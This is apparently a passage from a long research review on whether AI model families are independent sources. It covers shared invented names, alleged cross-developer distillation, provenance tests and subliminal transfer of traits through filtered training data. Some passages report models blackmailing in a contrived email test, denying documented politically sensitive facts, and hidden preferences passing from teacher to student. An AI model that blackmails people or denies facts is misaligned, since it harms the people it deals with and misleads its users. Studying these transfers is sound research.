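In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found much less agreement between families. They asked nine versions of Claude, about ten of GPT and one of Gemini to invent experts, such as a marine biologist for a brief biography or two scientists who share a Nobel Prize. Each version answered thirty prompts for a single expert, and most also answered thirty for a pair. Claude favoured Elena Vasquez, often paired with Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, which was not regularly paired with any other.

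The names also changed between versions. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of the single-expert answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6%. Elena Rodriguez, which had been common earlier, had almost disappeared by then. Brzozowski and Chung believe that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the names, but a change of training data could also have caused the decline.

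With thirty prompts, each answer counts for more than three percentage points, so the smaller figures are rough. The claim that the couple appears together far more often than chance also needs qualifying. Across all nine Claude versions, both names appeared in 26 answers, compared with about 13 expected if the names were unconnected. But in Claude Sonnet 4, the version where the names are most common, the excess was less than two answers. Of its 30 answers about pairs, Vasquez appeared in 18, Chen in 9 and both in 7, compared with about 5.4 expected.

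### One pool of names, different favourites

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the models draw on a common pool of names, places and jobs. If post-training exaggerates whichever item is slightly more likely, model families that share this pool can still differ in which item they use most.

Their data on OLMo fits this idea rather well. In OLMo's post-training stories, "Elara" is about 2.0 times as common as "Elias", which is about 2.4 times as common as "Mara". In the stories OLMo writes, these ratios rise to 7.4 and 10.5, both close to the original ratio raised to the power 2.7. Three names are too few to establish a rule, but if it held for another developer whose data had "Elias" twice as common as "Elara", that developer's model would write "Elias" about 6.5 times as often as "Elara". Larger gaps would require larger differences in the data or stronger amplification. Under the same rule,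 Gemini's preference for "Elias" over "Mara", at more than 20,000 to one, would require about a fortyfold difference in the data.

In a broader study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from twenty models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their prompts gave the models five pictograms to work into a story. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, but individual models had different favourites, such as Elias for Ministral 3, Elara for Qwen 3.6 and Tiber for Google's Gemma 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preferred Elias in every language, and had also preferred it with Hamilton and Mimno's plainer prompts. Popularity among parents does not explain the choices, since Leo made up 16.6% of characters in the French stories, compared with 0.7% of births.

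Mozo Quesada and colleagues then told each model to avoid its twenty most common names. Those names nearly vanished, but new ones became common. Gemma often used Hemlock, and a version of Gemma that another team had already trained to avoid clichés often used Fitzwilliam. The tendency to reuse a few names therefore seems more general than any particular name. Two model families can share this tendency because of similar post-training, even if they overuse different names.

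How independent the families look therefore depends on how the item is described. If Claude agents and Gemini agents both invent a lighthouse keeper, the second group adds almost no evidence, since either model would probably have produced him alone. If the Claude agents also call him Elias, that is more interesting, because Claude on its own uses the name only about nine times in a million words, and something in the prompt or the exchange would have to explain it. The solo baseline has to come from the exact version of each model in the experiment, because the names a model uses most often change between releases.

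These differences may not last. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers with invented authors on Zenodo, a public research archive, all attributed to two journals that do not exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. On another site, one fabricated paper listed her alongside Gemini's Aris Thorne. In 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Brzozowski said the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because text containing them now feeds into every model trained on the web.

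## Models trained on other developers' models

Hamilton's explanation of the Elias stories, that later models learned from GPT-3.5's answers, works only if developers train on the output of one another's models. Many do, but the evidence varies greatly from case to case. Some developers publish the data, and one company's owner admitted the practice in court. For the Chinese companies, the evidence is mostly accusations by American rivals and the American government.

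### Links that developers disclose

The clearest cases come from developers who release their training data. A developer who trains a model on the ChatGPT answers in WildChat teaches it to write like OpenAI's models. Ai2 used answers from OpenAI's models in two ways when building OLMo 3. It used them to select web pages for pretraining, and it used collections derived from WildChat in post-training.

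Ai2 acknowledges in its report on OLMo 3 that DeepSeek and Qwen models also wrote parts of that post-training data. OLMo 3 has therefore learned from the models of at least three other developers, one American and two Chinese. A researcher who adds it to an experiment on GPT or Qwen agents is adding a model trained partly on those families' output, though OLMo has the advantage that she can look up its training data.

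Inkling, the first model from former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, is a less fully documented case. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch but used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. According to Raschka, who publishes technical notes on new models, post-training began with example answers from open-weight teacher models, and most of the computing for post-training then went into reinforcement learning.

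Kimi's output must be a tiny share of Inkling's training data, since Thinking Machines Lab pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. But Kimi's influence need not be tiny. In the reasoning models that Karouzos and colleagues measured, most of the loss of variety came from training on example answers at the start of post-training.

Inkling's official documents do not reveal the connection. The European Union's form has a field for the models that generated a developer's synthetic data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) lists "internal models and third party models" there and names none. It marks the field for model dependencies as not applicable, because Inkling is the first version of its kind. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions synthetic data but no teacher model. Anyone compiling a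 family tree from these documents would record Inkling as trained partly on Common Crawl, with no ancestors.

The evidence about xAI comes from testimony by its owner, Elon Musk, who is suing OpenAI. During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. TechRound, citing the New York Times and Reuters, reports that Musk said AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI technology to train its own models. This admission is better evidence than a competitor's accusation because it helps his opponent, but "partly" could mean anything from a few thousand example answers to a large part of post-training. Musk also called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own, which suggests that some of the use was grading. A grading model's preferences still influence the model being trained, as the Qwen-based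 reward model's did in *Rufus-Air*, but the trained model doesn't learn from text the grader wrote.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare notes that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Just Security notes that OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic has given the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and, in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is one request and Claude's answer.

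| Company (models) | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none | over 151 million, May to July | reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | agentic coding, tool use |
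| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI (GLM) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | reasoning, cleaning data, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | rewriting coding sessions, grading answers |

In the September report, Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. In June, between the two reports, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of a large-scale effort.

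Some of these claims concern specific model versions. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. If that is right, Claude's influence on a student model depends on which Claude versions were available during the student's training.

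In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies have distilled billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, that MiniMax improved its M2 model with Claude and Gemini, and that StepFun improved its Step 4 with Claude and GPT. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also reports the agencies' claim that Z.AI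 had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning.

Most of the alleged targets are coding, mathematics and reasoning skills, which have little to do with stories about festivals or lighthouse keepers. But the NSA, CISA and FBI also list creative writing among the skills that DeepSeek extracted, and customer service dialogue and character creation among those that Alibaba extracted. These skills are the most likely to matter for the stories that agents tell.

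Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, so neither can have contributed to the original R1 or V3. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek later issued under the same names, but the list still doesn't reliably show which models were used to train which version.

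Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The six companies did not immediately reply to Shepard's requests for comment.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with all the companies it names. It also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that distillation reinforces the case for them. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, using request data and in some cases what partner companies had seen, but outsiders cannot inspect that evidence. The agencies speak for a government in a trade dispute with China. They may also have relied on the companies' findings, in which case the agencies' accounts and the companies' accounts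 are not independent evidence.

I think the general claim is very likely true. Model-written answers are cheap, Ai2 and Thinking Machines openly train on other developers' models, Musk has described the practice as common, and several companies have made detailed accusations. I am much less certain about the size of each contribution and about the agencies' judgement that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development.

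### What the exchange counts measure

The number of exchanges does not measure the amount of training data. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and says that in most of them Claude was cleaning up text Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal software, and Xiaomi used it to judge answers. These uses leave little of Claude's own prose in the training set, and a developer may discard many of the exchanges it does collect.

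The counts can also be too low. Transcripts that SenseTime bought from a reseller would not appear in Anthropic's figures as SenseTime's exchanges. The many answers from Claude and ChatGPT that people have posted on the web would not either, though every developer can collect them with the rest of Common Crawl.

If all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges had gone into training, at 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 151 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of the amount Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling. That is a small share, but the few post-training stories about lighthouses and Elias were a far smaller share of OLMo's data. The exchanges' influence would depend on the stage at which the developer used them and on the other data used at that stage.

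Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that it forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. An experimenter who tried to replicate a Claude result on Kimi or DeepSeek during those weeks may have been testing Claude twice. If so, the replication provided no independent evidence.

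Researchers who use a model through its developer's paid service may not know which model answered, particularly if they use a harness, as most work on agents requires. Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so researchers can avoid this problem by running a downloaded copy, even if they don't know what the model was trained on.

### The family tree and its unknown branches

More developers are alleged to have trained on Claude than on any other model. Anthropic and the agencies between them name eight, all Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.AI, StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Five of the six developers in the advisory, all but MiniMax, are alleged to have trained on GPT. OLMo's training on GPT is documented, and Musk has partly admitted that Grok was trained on it too. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly trained on both Gemini and Grok, and MiniMax allegedly trained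 on Gemini.

Some models trained on other developers' models have in turn been used to build new ones. DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote training data for OLMo 3, and Kimi K2.5 did the same for Inkling. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2.5 itself. A habit of Claude's could in principle have reached Inkling through Kimi, even if Thinking Machines never used Claude. A path from Claude through Qwen to OLMo 3 is unlikely, because the agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude to late 2025 and the Qwen models that wrote OLMo 3's data probably came earlier. DeepSeek's alleged distillation of GPT began in late 2024, so a path from GPT through DeepSeek to OLMo 3 is possible.

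These links form a network with several roots. Grok, for instance, may have been trained on GPT's outputs, and DeepSeek was allegedly trained on Grok's outputs and possibly on GPT's directly.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not publish their post-training data. None of these accusations is about distillation among them, but that is weak evidence that it does not happen. The agencies were writing about companies based in China, and each American company looks for misuse of its own models. Musk's admission became public only because a lawyer asked him. It is also unknown whether the closed American models were trained on text generated by Chinese models.

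The mistakes about writing systems that Fukui found Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek-V3 shared could have spread from one or two of those models. Fukui chose the four partly because they seemed unlikely to share training data, but according to Musk, xAI partly used OpenAI's technology, and the agencies list GPT-4o and several Claude models among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's pair, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, has no recorded link, so those two models seem more likely to be independent.

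A researcher can use an allegation without deciding whether it is true. Return to the lantern festival, and suppose that Claude agents hold one and Inkling agents do too. Earlier, a quirk of one family had a probability of 0.05 of appearing in an unrelated family and 0.6 of appearing in a student. If Kimi learned from Claude and Inkling from Kimi, the probability of seeing Claude's quirk in Inkling is

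0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

Under shared inheritance the festival has a probability of 0.8, so the replication favours inheritance over a quirk by only 2 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 for an unrelated family. If the researcher thinks the link from Claude to Kimi is only as likely as not, the festival's probability under a quirk is halfway between 0.38 and 0.05, or about 0.22, and the ratio is less than 4 to 1. Doubts about the accusations restore little of the lost evidence, because a fairly likely link is enough to explain the repetition. These figures, like the original ones, are illustrative.

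If Anthropic is right that Qwen was trained on Claude transcripts from version 3.5 onwards, a more direct test is to run the same experiment on Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. A festival that appears only in the later version may have come from Claude's text. Alibaba will have changed other things between versions, so the comparison can only suggest a cause, but it takes no more work than an ordinary replication and both models come from one developer.

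### Models that name the wrong maker

Without access to training data, the simplest test for copying is to ask a model who made it. Some models name another company. This is weak evidence that the developer copied, though people often treat it as proof, because it can happen for several ordinary reasons.

A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from a public set of ChatGPT conversations that its developer used openly. It may also have learned this from the web, where people have posted vast numbers of ChatGPT's answers, and articles about it, since late 2022. After training on that text, "ChatGPT" may be the likeliest name for the model to give, even if its developer never queried an OpenAI model. A third possibility is that the developer trained it on another company's model, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek did.

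A model giving its own name correctly is also weak evidence of independence, because its developer can add a few hundred training examples with the right name or put the name in the instructions that precede every conversation. Instructions can also make a model give a false name. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

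A habit that no developer has thought to correct would be a better clue. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually names invented experts Aris Thorne. The agencies claim that MiniMax's M2 learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models. If M2 also used that name for invented experts and the previous MiniMax model did not, the claim would gain some support.

### Comparing what two models write

Computer scientists have developed more careful tests of whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, consider a startup that downloads a company's model, trains it a little further and claims to have built it from scratch. The tester can only send prompts to the suspect model and read its replies.

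Their method compares the next token that two models choose. The tester draws random short prompts and avoids those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would complete in the same way. For *T* prompts, the similarity of the two models is

μ = (number of prompts on which both choose the same token) / *T*

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that have a similar purpose to the supposed parent but are unrelated to the suspect. She concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control. For example, the suspect might agree with the supposed parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50%. If the two rates varied independently, this ten-point gap would be about 4.5 standard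 errors, so a modest number of prompts can be enough.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Of the pairs it flagged, 90 to 95% were real derivatives, and it found 80 to 90% of all the real ones. Those rates may not hold for other sets of models. If the method found 85 of 100 real pairs and raised 7 false alarms, about 92% of the pairs it flagged would be real. If only 10 pairs were real and the number of false alarms stayed the same, it would find about 8.5 real pairs, and nearly half the pairs it flagged would be false alarms. The models tested were also much smaller than Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters.

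The method is designed for a model that continues from its parent's weights, as Composer 2.5 does from Kimi K2.5. Training a new model on another's answers leaves a weaker resemblance. The controls are also a problem. To test whether Kimi K3 is unusually close to Claude, a tester would naturally use GPT, Gemini and Grok as controls, but the agencies allege that Moonshot learned from all of them. If so, Kimi K3 would resemble the controls too, its agreement with Claude would look normal, and the test result would be negative.

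False positives are just as serious, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they may occur when models trained on similar data behave alike. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that separately trained models with similar data can behave more like each other than a model and its actual derivative do. How similarly two models behave therefore cannot prove or rule out that one descends from the other.

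Two model families with no common ancestor can produce more similar text than a parent model and its child. This is a flaw in the method for provenance testers, but a finding in its own right for someone counting independent replications. Establishing that neither developer copied the other would therefore not make their models independent sources.

### Training order and weights

Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted a test that would not give a false positive just because two models had similar training data. They use the fact that a language model memorises examples from late in training slightly better than those from early in training. They call this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which later writing covers traces of earlier writing. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so each training run has its own random order of examples.

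In their account, Alice has trained a model and recorded the order of her training examples. Bob has a model that may derive from hers. Alice takes a sample of the examples, measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in her run. If Bob's model is independent of her run, the correlation can differ from zero only by chance, whatever training text the two models share. With *n* examples, the standard deviation of the correlation is then about 1/√(*n* − 1). For 100,000 examples that is 0.003, so a correlation of 0.02 would be more than six standard deviations from zero.

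Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, so Alice can improve the test by dividing out the probabilities from a third, unrelated model. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the method to more than 40 derivatives of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million.

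One of their comparisons uses two Pythia models of the same size, one trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile without duplicates. The model trained on the text without duplicates shows a clear correlation with its own training order, and the other shows almost none, so the test correctly identifies them as separate training runs. Yet the two learned from nearly the same text and would presumably tell much the same stories, so an experimenter who replicated a result on the second model would have learned very little about its cause. The test only establishes that a model is independent of one training run, while replications also need independence from the training text.

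Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether Alice can recognise her model's writing from text alone. She repeats about the last one percent of her training several times, each time with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. This can work with a few hundred tokens. A simpler method, which looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of her training data, avoids retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

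This version comes closer to detecting distillation, since the text could be a training set. Ai2 could use it to check whether OLMo wrote part of a public collection of synthetic stories. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same check on their own models, but outsiders could not, because the order of those models' training examples is secret. An experiment would have to show whether any trace remains after Bob trains a new model on the text and discards the text.

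Other researchers have proposed tests that compare the weights of two models. Further training usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so a descendant's weights remain recognisably close to them. A student that starts from its own random weights and learns only from a teacher's answers has no such resemblance, however much of the teacher's style it picks up. If Cursor let anyone see the weights of Composer 2.5, a comparison would link that model to Kimi K2.5. The same test would find no connection between Kimi K2.5 and Inkling, although Inkling also learned from Kimi.

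## What a student model takes over from its teacher

Distillation weakens a replication only for the traits it passes on. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's transcripts, and those transcripts included a story that Claude often tells, then finding the story among Qwen agents adds little to finding it among Claude agents. If the transcripts contained only ways of debugging Python, Qwen is almost as good a check on the story as it would be without that training.

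### What the teacher's text contains

When a developer trains a student on a teacher's answers, the student becomes more likely to produce the same words in reply to similar prompts. It picks up whatever appears often enough in those answers, including favourite names, stock plots and a manner of speaking. Hamilton's account of how the name Elias spread from GPT-3.5 requires only this mechanism.

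A student model picks up its teacher's style especially easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students had picked up its style without its factual accuracy. In more targeted tests, they had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the ChatGPT data covered heavily.

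Developers have since learned to pass on ability as well as style, by collecting long worked solutions to the kinds of problem they want the student to solve. In January 2025, DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on its R1 model's reasoning, and they were much better at mathematics than the originals. That fits the 2023 result, since the students in that study did improve on tasks that their training data covered heavily.

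Transcripts of coding and reasoning probably carry little culture, because a proof or a bug fix seldom involves choices like whether to set a scene in a lighthouse or a bakery. A story consists almost entirely of such choices. Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude, mostly about coding and reasoning, therefore matter less for how a student model writes about myths and festivals than one would expect from their number. Code can still carry some culture, since a teacher that keeps naming the invented customers in a shop's test data Elena Vasquez will pass on the name with the code. A researcher could measure the difference by training one copy of a base model on a teacher's code and another on its chat, then asking both for stories.

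### Traits that survive a filter

The subject of a teacher's text is not enough to predict what a student will learn from it. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 20,000 prompts drawn from the mix that Ai2 used for OLMo 3's example answers, then trained a Qwen base model on the results. Gemma 3 tends to write despairing replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every exchange in which a judge model found any negative emotion, about 5% of them, but the student still wrote more despairing replies than a student trained on Llama's answers. Removing 10% of the exchanges lowered its average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scores are low, and Gemma's own replies were much more intense.

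The tendency to deny facts that are politically sensitive in China passed on more strongly. On a set of questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after a classifier had removed the only four exchanges it flagged as sensitive in China. This training raised the share of facts the Llama model denied from about 1% to about 35%.

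What a student takes over depends on the student as well as the teacher. Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail almost every time in a contrived test where it handles a company's email. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's ordinary answers did so in at most 1% of trials, while the same training raised the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play did not change Nemotron's rate. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with Qwen's cut it to 8.7%. A real developer's mixture of teachers may therefore dilute what each one passes on.

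*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Gemini post-trained only on example answers. It attributes this version's confusion about dates and its blackmail in a contrived test largely to the model that wrote those answers.

Draganov and colleagues found a related effect they called phantom transfer. They told a teacher to favour a subject such as Catholicism, had it answer ordinary questions, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. The most likely explanation is that the filter missed faint hints. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that about one in two hundred of the remaining answers contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different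 judge model, students named Catholicism about half as often. A teacher could pass on a preference for lantern festivals in the same way, by mentioning lamps and shared suppers slightly too often, and a search for "festival" would miss those answers.

### Number sequences and owls

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a transfer that faint hints of this kind cannot easily explain. They told a teacher in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named owls. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

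The preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that the teacher and student need the same initialisation, meaning the same parameter values before their training diverges. Call those values θ₀, and suppose a little further training moves the teacher to θ₀ + *d*. For a small change, the teacher's output on an input *x* shifts by about *J*(*x*)*d*, where *J*(*x*) records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. Now train the student, which starts at θ₀, to match the teacher's output on *x*. With a squared-error loss, one step of size η moves its parameters by

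*s* = η *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*d*

The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

*d* · *s* = η |*J*(*x*)*d*|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is, even a list of numbers, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If *d* made the teacher fonder of owls, the student will tend to become fonder of them too. A student with other starting values has other sensitivities, so matching the teacher's numbers need not affect what it writes about owls.

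Cloud and colleagues also showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the teacher three extra outputs with no purpose. A student with the same initialisation learned to recognise digits after being trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise.

The argument covers small changes to a model's parameters, whereas the owl-loving teacher had only received an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to connect the two in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, arguing that the instruction works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity and that the student's training reproduces this vector. They took such vectors from two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of which reasons before it answers. Each version's vector made the other version's number sequences easier to predict, but this did not happen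 between models of different families.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to a cheap method of further training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and learns a small correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

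α controls the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can have. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while *B* and *A* at rank 8 have 64,000 in total.

Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 number sequences per student and varying the rank. Students picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64. All four preferences were weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. It had named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training.

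Feng and colleagues found that Nief and colleagues had compared ranks using a single learning rate (the size of each training step), although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, rank 1 worked best. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences forty times was much less effective than adding new ones. Feng's earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), suggests this is because only a few positions in the sequences reveal the teacher's preference, and repetition adds no new ones.

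The choice of learning rate also limits how far these results apply to ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the rate that passed on the most preference, whereas a developer would more likely choose the rate that gives the best predictions on unseen examples. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for owls and dogs transferred only weakly at any rank.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. They used small open models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with a billion, whose developers had trained many versions under controlled conditions. The Pythia models described as having different initialisations actually had the same one, so the team trained two replacements. They trained each teacher to prefer an animal, had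 it write number sequences and trained students on these. Control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The team measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name across many training settings.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
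| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialisation and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared initialisation, though one helps a great deal. The medians cover only the students that beat every control, so the typical gain across all students in the lower rows is even smaller. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

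The measurements in the two papers can both be right. Nief and colleagues found no effect under full fine-tuning with 10,000 sequences, and Feng and colleagues found almost none at a similar scale. Tang and colleagues used much smaller models and measured probabilities, which can reveal a preference before it appears in sampled answers. But the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong, because both other teams obtained the effect with full fine-tuning. The paper's finding that the effect is fragile is better supported.

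The original failure to transfer a trait between different base models may likewise have been a matter of scale. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 before training, an increase that a smaller experiment could easily have missed.

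### What this means for two developers' models

The American agencies say that Moonshot's Kimi learned from Claude. This example assumes that they are right and that the two have separate base models. If Nief and colleagues' findings hold in general, and Moonshot fully fine-tuned Kimi, Kimi can have inherited only what Claude's text contains, including the hints that filters miss. If Tang and colleagues' results carry over to large models, a hidden signal can also pass, but probably a faint one.

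In the lantern festival example, a replication in an unrelated family favoured inheritance over a quirk by 16 to 1. If a hidden signal raised the probability of seeing Claude's quirk in Kimi from 0.05 to 0.08, roughly the Llama student's gain, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. If the student shared the teacher's base model and the probability rose by 35 points, as in the first row of the table, the ratio would be 2 to 1. With visible copying, using the earlier probability of 0.6, it would be 1.3 to 1. Nobody has measured these effects for festivals, but between developers, visible text looks like a much larger problem than hidden signals.

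Stories may also be harder to pass on in numbers than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that teachers given a preference by instruction passed it on meaningfully in only one of four models. Transfer failed when the preference was a whole statement, such as "AI is superior to humans". But more complicated traits can pass between copies of one model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none with a man's name.

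Dubiński and colleagues trained that student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens, not just on text. A company that collects Claude's answers through a paid service mostly gets only the text. A developer who distils an open model can compute all the probabilities, which may increase the hidden transfer of traits. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from different families. If two American companies distil the same open Chinese model, their models could therefore acquire a common trait even if neither company kept any text that mentions it.

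A researcher can test whether a particular item passes from teacher to student this way. After finding the same lantern festival among Gemma and Qwen agents, for example, they could train one copy of a base model on Gemma's ordinary answers and another on Llama's, then ask both to invent a village festival. If lanterns become common only in the copy trained on Gemma's answers, the festival can pass through distillation. The test is cheap, since Conmy paid about $3 for Gemma's 20,000 answers and $30 for a round of training.

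## How alike the answers and mistakes of different models are

Researchers who cannot find out what data a model was trained on can still measure how often it behaves like another model. Several teams have done this, some with questions that have right answers and others with open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor. Their results resemble values of ρ, the correlation in the formula for the effective number of replications. But most of the results depend heavily on how much agreement the team expected from unrelated models, and that baseline is hard to set.

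### Why researchers count shared mistakes

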